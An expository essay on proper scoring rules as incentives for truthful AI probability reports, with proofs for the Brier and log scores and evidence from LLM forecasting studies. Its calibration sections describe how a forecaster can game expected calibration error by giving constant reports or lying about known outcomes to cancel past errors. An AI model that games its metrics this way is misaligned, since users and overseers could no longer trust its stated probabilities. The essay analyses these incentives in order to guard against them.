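# Proper scoring rules as incentives for truthful probability reports from AI

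## What a probability report is and what it means to score one

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by turning the stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster who wants the best score on average can do no better than to state the probability it actually believes. Weather forecasters and statisticians worked out the idea in the 1950s. Economists later used it to decide how to pay experts, and machine learning engineers use some of the same formulas to train models.

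People now ask AI systems many questions that have no certain answer, such as whether a treatment will help, whether a company will default, or whether the system's previous answer was right. A probability like 90% is useful only if it reflects what the system has worked out. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) connect this problem to an older proposal for safe AI, the "oracle", a system that makes forecasts about the world and does not pursue goals of its own. An oracle needs a training objective, and they suggest that a proper scoring rule could serve as one.

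### Credence, report and outcome

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether a bill will become law by the end of the year. Given all its information, the system is 70% sure that the bill will pass, but it reports 90%. The bill passes in December.

In the example, the system's credence p, the probability it actually holds, is 0.7. Its report r, the probability it states, is 0.9. The outcome x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so here it is 1. The grader sees r and x but not p.

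The exaggerated report of 0.9 gets a better score here than a truthful 0.7 would have under any sensible formula, because 0.9 is closer to 1. A formula can encourage truthfulness only through the score the forecaster expects before the outcome is known. With a credence of 0.7, the system expects bills like this one to fail three times in ten, and a good formula penalizes a report of 90% enough in those cases that the system expects to score better by reporting 70%.

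### How a language model gives a probability

A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A researcher can read these probabilities directly, for instance by asking a yes-or-no question and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Users mostly get probabilities by asking the model to write down how likely its answer is to be correct. That figure is the model's stated confidence. A model can also forecast an event, such as the passing of the bill, by writing the probability of the event itself rather than its confidence in an answer.

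A model's stated confidence can differ from the probability it would put on the word "Yes". The model generates a figure such as "90%" as text, token by token, and nothing in that process forces the two to match.

Token probabilities have one claim to special standing, which is that models already learn to produce them by training on a proper score. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the loss engineers minimize when they train large language models is the negative of the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. But in that training, the model is predicting the next piece of text in a document. Its probabilities may be very good predictions of how a sentence will continue and still reflect what people tend to write rather than what is true.

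People disagree about what p corresponds to in a trained network. It could be the token probability, or a value that a second, smaller model is trained to read from the network's internal activity. It could also be inferred from behavior, so that a model has a credence of 0.7 if, over many choices, it acts as someone who was 70% sure would act. A sceptic can reply that none of these is a belief. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that an AI model has explicit beliefs, so that a report can count as honest when it reflects them. Most of the theory of scoring needs the same assumption, at least for its claims about honesty.

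### Truthful, calibrated, accurate

A report r is truthful if it equals the forecaster's credence p. Reports are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. A report is accurate to the degree that it is close to what happened. In meteorology, Murphy (1993) distinguished three qualities of forecasts in *What is a good forecast?* He called the match between forecasts and the forecaster's own judgment "consistency", the match between forecasts and observations "quality", and the benefit people get from acting on forecasts "value". Truthfulness is a form of consistency, while calibration and accuracy are forms of quality.

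Truthfulness and calibration can each hold without the other. Suppose a model reports 0.9 whenever its credence is 0.7, and 90% of those events happen. These reports are perfectly calibrated, but none of them is truthful. If the model instead reported 0.7 each time, its reports would be truthful but no longer calibrated.

Real records leave the same ambiguity. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain from the US Weather Bureau:

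| Forecast probability of rain | Observed frequency of rain |
|---|---|
| 0.00–0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.20–0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.40–0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.60–0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 0.50 |

The forecasters had skill, since rain came more often the higher they put its probability. But when they put the chance at 80% or more, it rained only half the time, and Brier concluded that they should adjust their scale. The table cannot show whether they believed the probabilities they reported and were overconfident, or privately had doubts and overstated the chance of rain to be safe. Inferring a forecaster's credences from frequencies requires some further assumption about the forecaster.

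Someone who doubts that language models have credences can't ask whether a model's reports match its credences, but can still assess the reports for calibration and accuracy. Both standards compare reports with events, so they apply to any device that outputs numbers.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being accurate. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Brier's proposed score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2, the worst possible. That forecaster would have scored 0.42, while the ten actual forecasts, which tended to be higher when it rained, scored 0.19.

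### Scoring rules and properness

The Brier score of a single yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the report r and the outcome x, (r − x)². It is a loss, so lower is better, and its negative can be used as a reward. Brier's original formula added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score. Under the single-difference version, the two forecasters above score 0.21 and 0.095. In the bill example, the report of 90% scores 0.01, and a truthful report of 70% would have scored 0.09.

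Write S(r, x) for any scoring rule in which higher is better. Before the outcome comes in, the forecaster can work out an expected score for each report it might make: the score it would get if the event happens, weighted by p, plus the score it would get if the event does not happen, weighted by 1 − p. The rule is proper if, whatever the credence p and whatever the alternative report r,

p · S(p, 1) + (1 − p) · S(p, 0) ≥ p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0).

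The left side is the expected score of a truthful report, and the right side is the expected score of any other report. The rule is strictly proper if the left side is strictly larger whenever r differs from p. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) makes the same distinction by calling a rule proper if the truthful forecast maximizes the expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast does.

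For the bill, a report of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A report of 90% has 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Exaggerating improves the score a little if the bill passes but worsens it much more if the bill fails, so a system with a credence of 70% should expect a worse score from reporting 90%. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, so for every credence, any other report has a worse expected score. The proof appears later, with the discussion of how to choose between the two scores.

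A scoring rule must be strictly proper, not just proper, to reward the truth over every other report. Suppose the grader gives one point if the report fell on the right side of 50% and none otherwise. A system with a credence of 0.7 expects 0.7 points from saying 70%, and the same from saying 90% or 51%. The rule is proper, since the truth is never a worse choice, but it gives the system no reason to prefer the truth to a large overstatement. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) mention the limiting case of a rule that gives the same score whatever happens, which is also proper.

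The weights in the inequality are the forecaster's own credences, so properness concerns honesty rather than knowledge. Even an ignorant forecaster with a foolish credence maximizes the expected score, as calculated from that credence, by reporting it truthfully.

The inequality also assumes that credences are probabilities. A model asked in two separate conversations whether the bill will pass and whether it will fail might answer 60% both times. Norton's *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* shows that if a forecaster really holds such credences, its best reports under the Brier score are the credences rescaled to add up to one, here 50% and 50%. The score therefore rewards the forecaster for misstating its credences. Norton objects to philosophers using scores to prove that credences must be probabilities, but he finds the assumption harmless when the aim is only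 to elicit credences. It is less clearly harmless with language models, because their answers to a question and its opposite may not add up to one.

### Where the idea came from

Brier, a statistician at the Weather Bureau, complained that the grading systems of the day tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect one's grade than to work out the weather. A 1951 paper by Brier and Allen, which Norton cites, shows how this happens with temperature. A forecaster graded on exact hits should announce the most probable temperature, one graded on average absolute error should announce the median, and one graded on root-mean-square error should announce the mean. The best number to announce therefore depends on the grading rule, even when the forecaster's view of tomorrow's weather stays the same. Brier proposed asking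 for probabilities instead and grading them by the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened.

I. J. Good came to the subject from the theory of rational choice. In a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, published the next year as *Rational Decisions*, Good suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and noted a connection with information theory. The log score descends from this method. John McCarthy, better known as a founder of artificial intelligence, published a paper in 1956 on paying for forecasts so as to "keep the forecaster honest". In a later letter, McCarthy (1981) recalled that getting the weatherman's actual subjective probabilities was only the first problem. The second was to get the weatherman to carry out the costly experiments that the client would have wanted, and the solution amounted to selling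 the weatherman the client's business, with a fair side bet on the weather. Leonard Savage's 1971 paper considered further uses, including choosing between experts on their past record and training people to assess their own probabilities.

Norton distinguishes Brier, who used the score to match forecasts to frequencies, from McCarthy and his successors, who used it to elicit credences. The distinction fits Brier's mathematics, which shows that a forecaster who must give the same forecast every day scores best by giving the observed frequency. It fits his motive less well, because he was concerned with honesty. His stated worry was that grading leads a forecaster to announce "something other than what he thinks will occur".

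### What the guarantee needs

The inequality is arithmetic, so no experiment could overturn it. Whether it is informative about a particular AI system depends on four conditions.

1. Someone observes the outcome and records it correctly. The formula takes x as given. If the grader (the person, program or model that records the outcome) sometimes marks right answers wrong, the report with the best expected score is the probability that the grader will record a "yes", which may not be the probability that the answer is true.

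2. The forecaster wants the expected score and nothing else. A wish to please the reader or to steer a decision can outweigh the score, and so can a prize. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, show that forecasters do best by telling the truth when each receives their own score as payment, and often do better by exaggerating when only the top scorer wins.

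3. The report does not affect the outcome. McCarthy wrote this down as an assumption in 1956: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", in the wording that Boeken and colleagues quote, where the principal is whoever asks for the forecast. They observe that most later work assumes the same thing and that practice often violates it. A forecast of heavy traffic, for example, may send drivers onto other roads.

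4. The question that the grader scores is the question people want answered. Someone who asks about the bill may really want to know whether the policy will take effect, and a bill can pass and then die in court. Some questions have answers that nobody can check, and there the grader has to score a stand-in, such as whether a panel of reviewers finds the answer convincing. A strictly proper score will then draw out the system's honest probability that the panel is convinced.

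## Choosing a score: why the log and Brier scores reward the actual credence

Most people who grade probabilities use either the Brier score or the log score. Both are strictly proper, and each proof takes a few lines of algebra. The proofs also show how much a forecaster loses by misstating its credence, which differs between the two scores.

### The Brier score

A system with credence p reports r. If the event happens, its Brier loss is (1 − r)², and if the event does not happen, its loss is r². The system puts probability p on the first case and 1 − p on the second, so it expects a loss of

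p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term on the right, p(1 − p), depends only on the credence, so the system's report can't change it. The second term, a square, is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so only the truthful report is optimal.

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who honestly reports a credence p still expects to lose p(1 − p), which is largest (0.25) at a credence of 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. Reporting r instead adds (r − p)² to the expected loss. Overstating or understating any credence by 20 percentage points therefore adds 0.04.

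### The log score

The log score is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm. These numbers are never positive, so it is often easier to work with their negatives, the log loss. The system expects a log loss of −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Subtracting what it would expect from the truthful report leaves the cost of misreporting:

KL(p‖r) = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

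This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to r, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. In *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, Frongillo and Waggoner prove in one line that the log score is strictly proper, by noting that the divergence is zero when r = p and positive for every other r.

To see why, take the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which is an equality only at t = 1. Applying it to t = r/p and to t = (1 − r)/(1 − p) gives

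p ln(r/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) ≤ (r − p) + (p − r) = 0.

The left side is the divergence with its sign reversed, so the divergence can't be negative, and it is zero only if r = p. (If the system is certain that the event will happen, its expected loss is just −ln r, which is smallest at r = 1.)

Under the log score, the expected loss from misreporting depends on more than the gap between the report and the credence. A system with a credence of 70% loses an expected 0.154 by reporting 90%, but only 0.082 by reporting 50%.

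### Four formulas at a credence of 70%

The table shows the loss that the system that is 70% sure a bill will pass expects from each report, under the two strictly proper scores and two formulas that people often use instead. Absolute error is the gap between the report and the outcome. The error rate counts a mistake when the report is on the wrong side of 50%, and half a mistake when the report is exactly 50%.

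| Report | Brier loss | Log loss | Absolute error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.420 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.340 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | 1.389 | 0.304 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 0.300 | infinite | 0.300 | 0.30 |

Absolute error rewards exaggeration. If the system's credence is 0.7 and it reports r, its expected loss is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r, which falls as r rises, so the system does best by reporting 1. Frongillo and Waggoner explain that absolute error elicits the median of the forecaster's distribution. When outcomes are coded 0 and 1, the median for an event that is more likely than not is 1. The linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, has the same fault, because on a yes-or-no question it equals one minus the absolute error.

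Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, imagines someone about to pick a ball blindly from an urn that contains three, colored red, green and blue. A person who gives each color a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A person who gives each color a probability of zero has a total error of only 1, even though one of the colors must come up. Taking the square root of the total squared error also ruins it as a score because, as Levinstein notes, someone who is 90% sure would then expect to do better by reporting 100%.

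These mistakes still turn up in AI training. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a recent proposal uses a reward that is not proper. It rewards a language model according to the absolute difference between its stated confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy.

The error rate is proper but not strictly proper, since it treats every report above 50% alike. But accuracy, one minus the error rate, is the usual way to judge a yes-or-no classifier. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences by the evaluation measures each paper used. Accuracy appeared in more than half of the papers at two of the conferences, while the Brier score appeared in fewer than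 15% and log loss in fewer than 5%.

### Every proper score comes from a convex curve

Many other formulas are strictly proper too, and one recipe produces all of them. McCarthy and Savage worked it out, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave a rigorous version. It starts from a convex function G, a curve that never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points. Writing G′(r) for the slope of the curve at r, the score is

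S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the event happens,

S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r) if it does not.

Any score built this way is proper, and every proper score has this form, provided it is finite (except that it may be minus infinity when a forecaster gave zero probability to what happened). The score is strictly proper exactly when the curve has no straight stretches.

The reason is visible on a graph of expected score against the forecaster's credence p. For a fixed report r, the expected score is p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0), which is a straight line in p. Substituting the two formulas turns it into G(r) + (p − r)G′(r), the tangent to the curve G at r. The forecaster's expected score is therefore the tangent's height at p if it reports r, and the curve's height at p if it reports truthfully. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so misreporting never raises the expected score. If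 the curve also has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point, so every misreport lowers the expected score.

The argument also works in reverse. Under any proper score, each possible report gives a straight line, and the honest report gives the highest line at the forecaster's credence. The upper edge of these lines is convex, as it is for any collection of straight lines.

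For the Brier score, used as a reward, the curve is G(p) = −p(1 − p). It falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.25 at p = 0.5 and rises back to 0 at p = 1. At p = 0.9 its height is −0.09 and its slope is 0.8, so the tangent there has a height of −0.09 − 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.25 at p = 0.7, which matches the expected loss of 0.25 in the table. For the log score, the curve is G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the negative of Shannon's entropy. For accuracy, the curve is a V with its lowest point at 50%. The tangent at any report above 50% runs along the right arm of the V, so all those reports earn the same expected score.

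### Why better information is worth having

McCarthy wanted a payment that would also lead the weatherman to carry out costly experiments, and convexity provides one. Suppose the system can look up how a key senator plans to vote, and expects the answer either to raise its credence from 70% to 90% or to lower it to 50%, with equal probability. Without looking, an honest system expects a Brier loss of 0.21. If it looks, it expects 0.09 in one case and 0.25 in the other, an average of 0.17. The same lookup lowers the expected log loss from 0.611 to 0.509. The average height of two points on a convex curve is at least the height of the curve between them, so free information never lowers an honest forecaster's expected score.

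Accuracy gives no such incentive here. The system's expected accuracy is 70% without the lookup and also 70% with it, the average of 90% and 50%. The lookup can't lower the credence below 50%, so it doesn't raise expected accuracy.

A system that maximizes its expected score will look for more evidence only if the expected gain outweighs the effort of looking. The person asking can increase that gain by multiplying the score by a constant greater than 1, which leaves the best report unchanged. Frongillo and Waggoner list several recent attempts to find the shape of scoring curve that most encourages forecasters to make an effort.

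In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the Brier score to train a language model that searches a news archive before it forecasts. They prove that the model's shortfall from the best possible forecast is the sum of an information gap, from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, from stating something other than what its evidence supports. Maximizing the expected score minimizes this sum. On 230 events not used in training, the model's average Brier loss fell from 0.731 to 0.626 (on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2). When they swapped the evidence gathered by different versions of the model, they found that both searching and reporting had improved.

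### A score as an average over decisions

The convex recipe allows infinitely many scores. A 1989 theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish helps to choose among them, because it relates each score to the decisions people make with the forecasts.

Suppose a company must decide whether to prepare for the new law. Preparing costs it c if the bill fails, and not preparing costs it 1 − c if the bill passes. If the company trusts a reported probability r that the bill will pass, it expects to lose c(1 − r) by preparing and (1 − c)r by not preparing, so it should prepare when r is above the threshold c.

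Now suppose many companies rely on the same report, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the bill passes, the companies with thresholds above r have made a mistake, and each loses 1 − c. The average loss over all the companies is (1 − r)²/2. If the bill fails, the companies with thresholds below r have made a mistake, and the average loss is r²/2. The Brier loss is exactly twice the average loss in each case, so it measures how much a forecast costs companies whose thresholds are spread evenly.

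Log loss adds up the same mistakes but weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), as Flores and colleagues set out. This weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 100 at 1% and about 1,000 at 0.1%. Log loss therefore puts much more emphasis on decisions where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, such as whether to evacuate a town when a dam has a small chance of failing.

Apart from some technical conditions, every proper score is a weighted total of this kind. It is strictly proper if every range of thresholds, however narrow, has some weight. A system that reports 90% when its credence is 70% changes only the decisions with thresholds between 70% and 90%, and judged by its 70% credence, each of those decisions is worse. Accuracy puts all its weight on the 50% threshold, so misreporting lowers the expected score only when the report and the credence are on opposite sides of 50%.

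Levinstein concludes that no single score is right for everyone, since the right one depends on which decisions a person expects to face. Medical statisticians have raised a related objection to the Brier score. Doctors choosing whom to biopsy might consider thresholds between 5% and 20%, but the Brier score also averages over thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues respond with versions of the log and Brier scores that average only over a plausible range. These versions make sense for comparing finished models, but they are weaker as incentives, because a score with no weight above 20% gives the same result to reports of 50% and 90%.

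### Log or Brier

The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a system reports 99% and the event does not happen, its Brier loss is 0.98 and its log loss is 4.6. At 99.9%, the Brier loss rises only to 0.998, while the log loss rises to 6.9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making models, favors log loss for this reason when the main concern is avoiding catastrophic false confidence.

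The difference matters most for rare events. Suppose a system's credence in an accident is 1 in 1,000, but it reports 1 in 10,000. Its expected Brier loss rises by less than one millionth, which gives it little incentive to report accurately. Its expected log loss rises by about 0.0014, which is still small but more than a thousand times larger.

The advantage of the Brier score is that no single forecast can ruin a record. Under the log score, one report of 0% for an event that then happens gives an infinite loss, and the forecaster's average stays infinite from then on. Even when all losses are finite, a few extreme reports can dominate the average. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten people who had all forecast the same 21 world events. The rankings by Brier score and log score had a correlation of only 0.15. One person who liked extreme forecasts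 came third on the Brier score and last on the log score. The sample is too small for the exact correlation to mean much, but the example shows that two strictly proper scores can rank the same forecasters very differently.

With more than two possible outcomes, the log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. Gneiting and Raftery cite a proof that, under mild conditions, it is essentially the only proper score that does so. The Brier score also depends on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability. Suppose two forecasters each gave the winner of a three-way election a 50% chance, but one split the rest evenly between the losers and the other put it all on one loser. Their log scores are equal, but the first forecaster has the better Brier score.

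Another practical advantage of the Brier score is that it can be estimated even when nobody can read a model's probabilities directly. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) estimates it from just two samples of a model's output. One way is to add a point for each sample that matches the real text and subtract a point if the samples match each other. On average, the result is one minus the model's Brier loss.

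Engineers often clip the log score, putting a floor under the probability so that a single forecast can't produce an infinite loss. Ye and colleagues point out that the clipped score is no longer exactly proper. At the extremes, it can reward a false report. Suppose the grader treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when it scores the outcome that happened, and a system has a credence of 1 in 500. If the system reports this truthfully, its expected loss is about 0.0144. If it reports zero, its loss is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, when the event happens and zero when it doesn't, so its expected loss is about 0.0138, which is lower than for the truthful report.

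A safer version limits the report itself to a fixed range before scoring it, for example by raising reports below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowering those above 99.9% to 99.9%. A system then can't improve its expected score by misreporting, but some misreports have the same expected score as an honest report. A system with a credence of 1 in 10,000, for instance, expects the same score from every report between 0 and 0.1%. The score is therefore still proper but no longer strictly proper, which matters if the question is about a rare catastrophe.

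When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the person choosing the score can put more weight on the relevant thresholds. The beta family of scores gives a threshold c a weight proportional to c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1). Setting both α and β to 1 gives the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. Merkle and Steyvers suggest first setting the ratio α/(α + β) to a false alarm's share of the combined harm from one false alarm and one miss. If missing a failure is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio should be 0.1. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use a score with α = 2 and β = 4, alongside the log and Brier scores, to grade AI agents' step-by-step estimates of their chance of completing a task.

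An asymmetric score penalizes errors more heavily in one part of the scale, but a forecaster still gets its best expected score by reporting its actual credence, not by shading it toward caution. But very large values of α and β concentrate the weight so tightly that the score is strictly proper only in a technical sense. Merkle and Steyvers find that with α = 30 and β = 90, forecasters who always say 50% and forecasters who always say 85% get practically the same score.

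In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of score matters in training. They trained the same language model with five strictly proper scores on 7,076 questions about news events, then tested each version on 965 others. The results for three of the scores are below. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across groups of similar reports.

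| Training reward | Brier loss | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 |
| Beta, α = β = 8 | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 |

The log and Brier scores gave nearly equal results, and both clearly improved on the original model. The small differences in overall performance were not stable when the researchers repeated these two training runs with different random seeds. The beta score did worst of the five, although each beta version had only one training run. It concentrates its weight on thresholds near 50%, which makes it the closest of the five to plain accuracy. So for ordinary questions, the choice between log and Brier seems to matter less than avoiding a score that gives little weight to most of the scale.

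### What next-word training does and does not score

Next-word training uses the log score to grade a language model's probabilities for each token in a document. By the proof above, the model minimizes its expected loss when those probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding text in the kind of text it trains on.

The guarantee covers those token probabilities, but not a probability that the model writes out as text. Suppose the training documents contain many quiz answers followed by "I'm 90% sure", and the people who wrote this were right 70% of the time. When the model predicts the number in such a sentence, the log score rewards it for predicting "90", whether or not the quiz answer was right. A model that has learned this text perfectly will therefore reproduce the writers' overconfidence, even if it could work out from the rest of its training data that such answers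 are right only 70% of the time.

Tan and colleagues cite studies that found overconfident statements both in models that had just been through this kind of training and in models trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives a reward for each. To reward a model for stating its actual credence, a trainer has to check whether the answer was right and apply a strictly proper score to the stated probability and that result. If the reward also includes a bonus for a correct answer, the trainer has to design the score and the bonus together.

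## Why calibration error should not be the target

The Brier and log scores grade each forecast separately, while calibration is a property of a whole record of forecasts. A forecaster can usually lower its calibration error by stating probabilities other than its credences. So although people want calibrated forecasts, training a model to minimize its calibration error, or releasing the version with the smallest error, puts pressure on the model to misreport.

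### How graders compute calibration error

The standard measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The grader sorts n forecasts into groups with similar reports, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each group g, which holds n_g forecasts, the grader compares the average report r̄_g with the fraction f_g of events that happened, then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ_g (n_g/n) · |r̄_g − f_g|.

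If a group's reports average 72% and 60% of its events happened, its gap is 0.12.

There is another way to get the same number. Subtract the outcome (1 or 0) from each report, add up these differences within each group, drop the sign of each group's total, add the totals together and divide by n:

ECE = (1/n) Σ_g |Σ_{i in g} (r_i − x_i)|.

In this form it is easier to see the weakness. An overestimate and an underestimate in the same group cancel before either one counts.

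### Giving the same answer every time

Suppose one forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event, while another knows only the base rate, the overall frequency of such events, and reports that every time, like the forecaster in Brier's example who always said 30%. With unlimited data, both are perfectly calibrated, so both have an ECE of zero.

With a finite number of forecasts, a truthful forecaster can have a higher ECE than one that always says 50%. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No two are the same, so if the grader groups only identical reports, each truthful report is in its own group. The observed frequency in each group is then either 0 or 1, which is at least 1/3 away from the report. The truthful forecaster's ECE is therefore at least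 1/3 however long the record, and on average it is about 0.48. The forecaster that always says 50% has a single large group, and its expected ECE over 1,000 forecasts is about 0.013.

Graders normally use wider groups to avoid this, but that only reduces the problem. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that with m groups, chance alone gives the truthful forecaster an error on the order of √(m/n), while the constant forecaster's error is on the order of √(1/n). In the same example, with 1,000 forecasts in ten equal groups, the truthful forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.039, three times that of the forecaster that always says 50%. Even a forecaster that always says 52%, which is wrong on average, has an expected ECE of only about 0.022.

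These are averages, but Hartline and colleagues prove that, whatever the outcomes, a forecaster, even a truthful one, never raises its ECE by replacing all its reports with their average. The second formula shows why. With one group, all the differences go into a single total, where positive and negative ones cancel. With several groups, the formula takes the absolute value of each group's total before adding them, so differences in separate groups can't cancel. The same result holds for every calibration measure that was in use when they wrote. A system trained hard enough on any of these measures would learn to report the same probability for every question.

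### The papal conclave

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a case where the constant answer is obviously the less useful one. A hundred cardinals meet to elect one of themselves pope, and a forecaster has to answer a hundred questions of the form "Will Cardinal X become pope?"

One forecaster gives each of the hundred cardinals a 1% chance. One cardinal wins, so the observed frequency is exactly 1% and the ECE is 0. The Brier loss is (0.99² + 99 × 0.01²)/100 = 0.0099.

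Another forecaster has followed church politics. It gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The front-runners won 20% of the time, so the gap in the 10% group is 0.1. None of the others won, so the gap in the 0.5% group is 0.005. The ECE is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.005, or about 0.0098. The Brier loss is (0.9² + 4 × 0.1² + 95 × 0.005²)/100, or about 0.0085.

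So the informed forecaster has a better Brier score but a worse ECE than the uninformed one. It also does better on the log score, by a wider margin than on the Brier score, with an average log loss of 0.032 compared with 0.056 for the uninformed forecaster.

The informed forecaster was lucky that a front-runner won. If an outsider had won, its Brier loss would have been about 0.0104, slightly worse than the 0.0099 of its rival, which says 1% every time. But by its own credences the two cases are about equally likely, so reporting what it knows gives it an expected loss of about 0.0095, which is still lower than its rival's. Under ECE, it is certain to do worse by being truthful, because its ECE is about 0.01 in both cases and its rival's is 0.

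### The three parts of the Brier score

The two measures disagree because the Brier score contains a calibration term and something else as well. Suppose all the reports in a group are the same number r, and a fraction f of the group's events happen. The group's average Brier loss is then

(r − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which is zero if all or none of the events happened and largest if half of them did.

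The average of this within-group variance splits again. Write x̄ for the overall frequency of the event. The variance of all the outcomes together is x̄(1 − x̄), and part of it consists of differences between the groups' frequencies. Taking that part away leaves the variance within groups. Altogether,

Brier loss = x̄(1 − x̄) − Σ_g (n_g/n)(f_g − x̄)² + Σ_g (n_g/n)(r_g − f_g)².

The first term is base uncertainty, which depends on the questions, not the forecaster. The second is discrimination, which lowers the loss and grows as the reports better separate events that happen from events that don't. The last is calibration, which resembles ECE but squares the gaps instead of taking their absolute values.

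| Forecaster | Base uncertainty | Discrimination | Calibration term | Brier loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every cardinal | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 10% for five front-runners | 0.0099 | 0.0019 | 0.0005 | 0.0085 | 0.0098 |

The informed forecaster gains 0.0019 by picking out the front-runners and loses 0.0005 because its probabilities don't match the observed frequencies. ECE measures only the mismatch, so training on it doesn't reward a forecaster for distinguishing likely outcomes from unlikely ones. When the number of forecasts is limited, it can discourage such distinctions, because each one creates another group whose observed frequency can differ from the forecast by chance.

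Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that every proper score divides, as the Brier score does, into a calibration term and a term for how much the outcomes vary within groups.

### Making up for past errors

When outcomes arrive one at a time, a forecaster can also use new reports to cancel old errors. Suppose it has honestly reported 50% three times, and all three events happened. The reports in that group add up to 1.5 and the outcomes to 3, so the summed error is 1.5. The forecaster is certain that the answer to the next question is no. If it truthfully reports 0%, the new report adds no error and the sum stays at 1.5. If it reports 50%, the reports in the group add up to 2 while the outcomes still add up to 3, so the summed error falls to 1.0. Two more dishonest reports of the same kind bring it to zero.

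Under the Brier score, each of these lies would cost 0.25, and nothing that happened earlier would make up for it.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) turns this trick into a complete strategy. In its example, events come in blocks of three: a fair coin flip, an event that certainly won't happen, and one that certainly will. A truthful forecaster says 50%, 0%, 100% in every block. Over 100 blocks, the number of heads misses 50 by about 4 on average, and that is the truthful forecaster's summed calibration error. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the coin. If the coin lands heads, the forecaster says 50% for the impossible event too, and if it lands tails, the forecaster says 50% for the certain one. Every block then puts one "yes" and one "no" into the 50% group, so the calibration is perfect. But the strategic forecaster has lied once per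 block about an event whose outcome it knew, and its Brier loss is twice that of the truthful one (0.167 against 0.083).

The strategy works only if the forecaster can see its record as it goes along. An AI system that issues forecasts every day and is rewarded for its calibration over the year could meet this condition.

### Calibration without any knowledge

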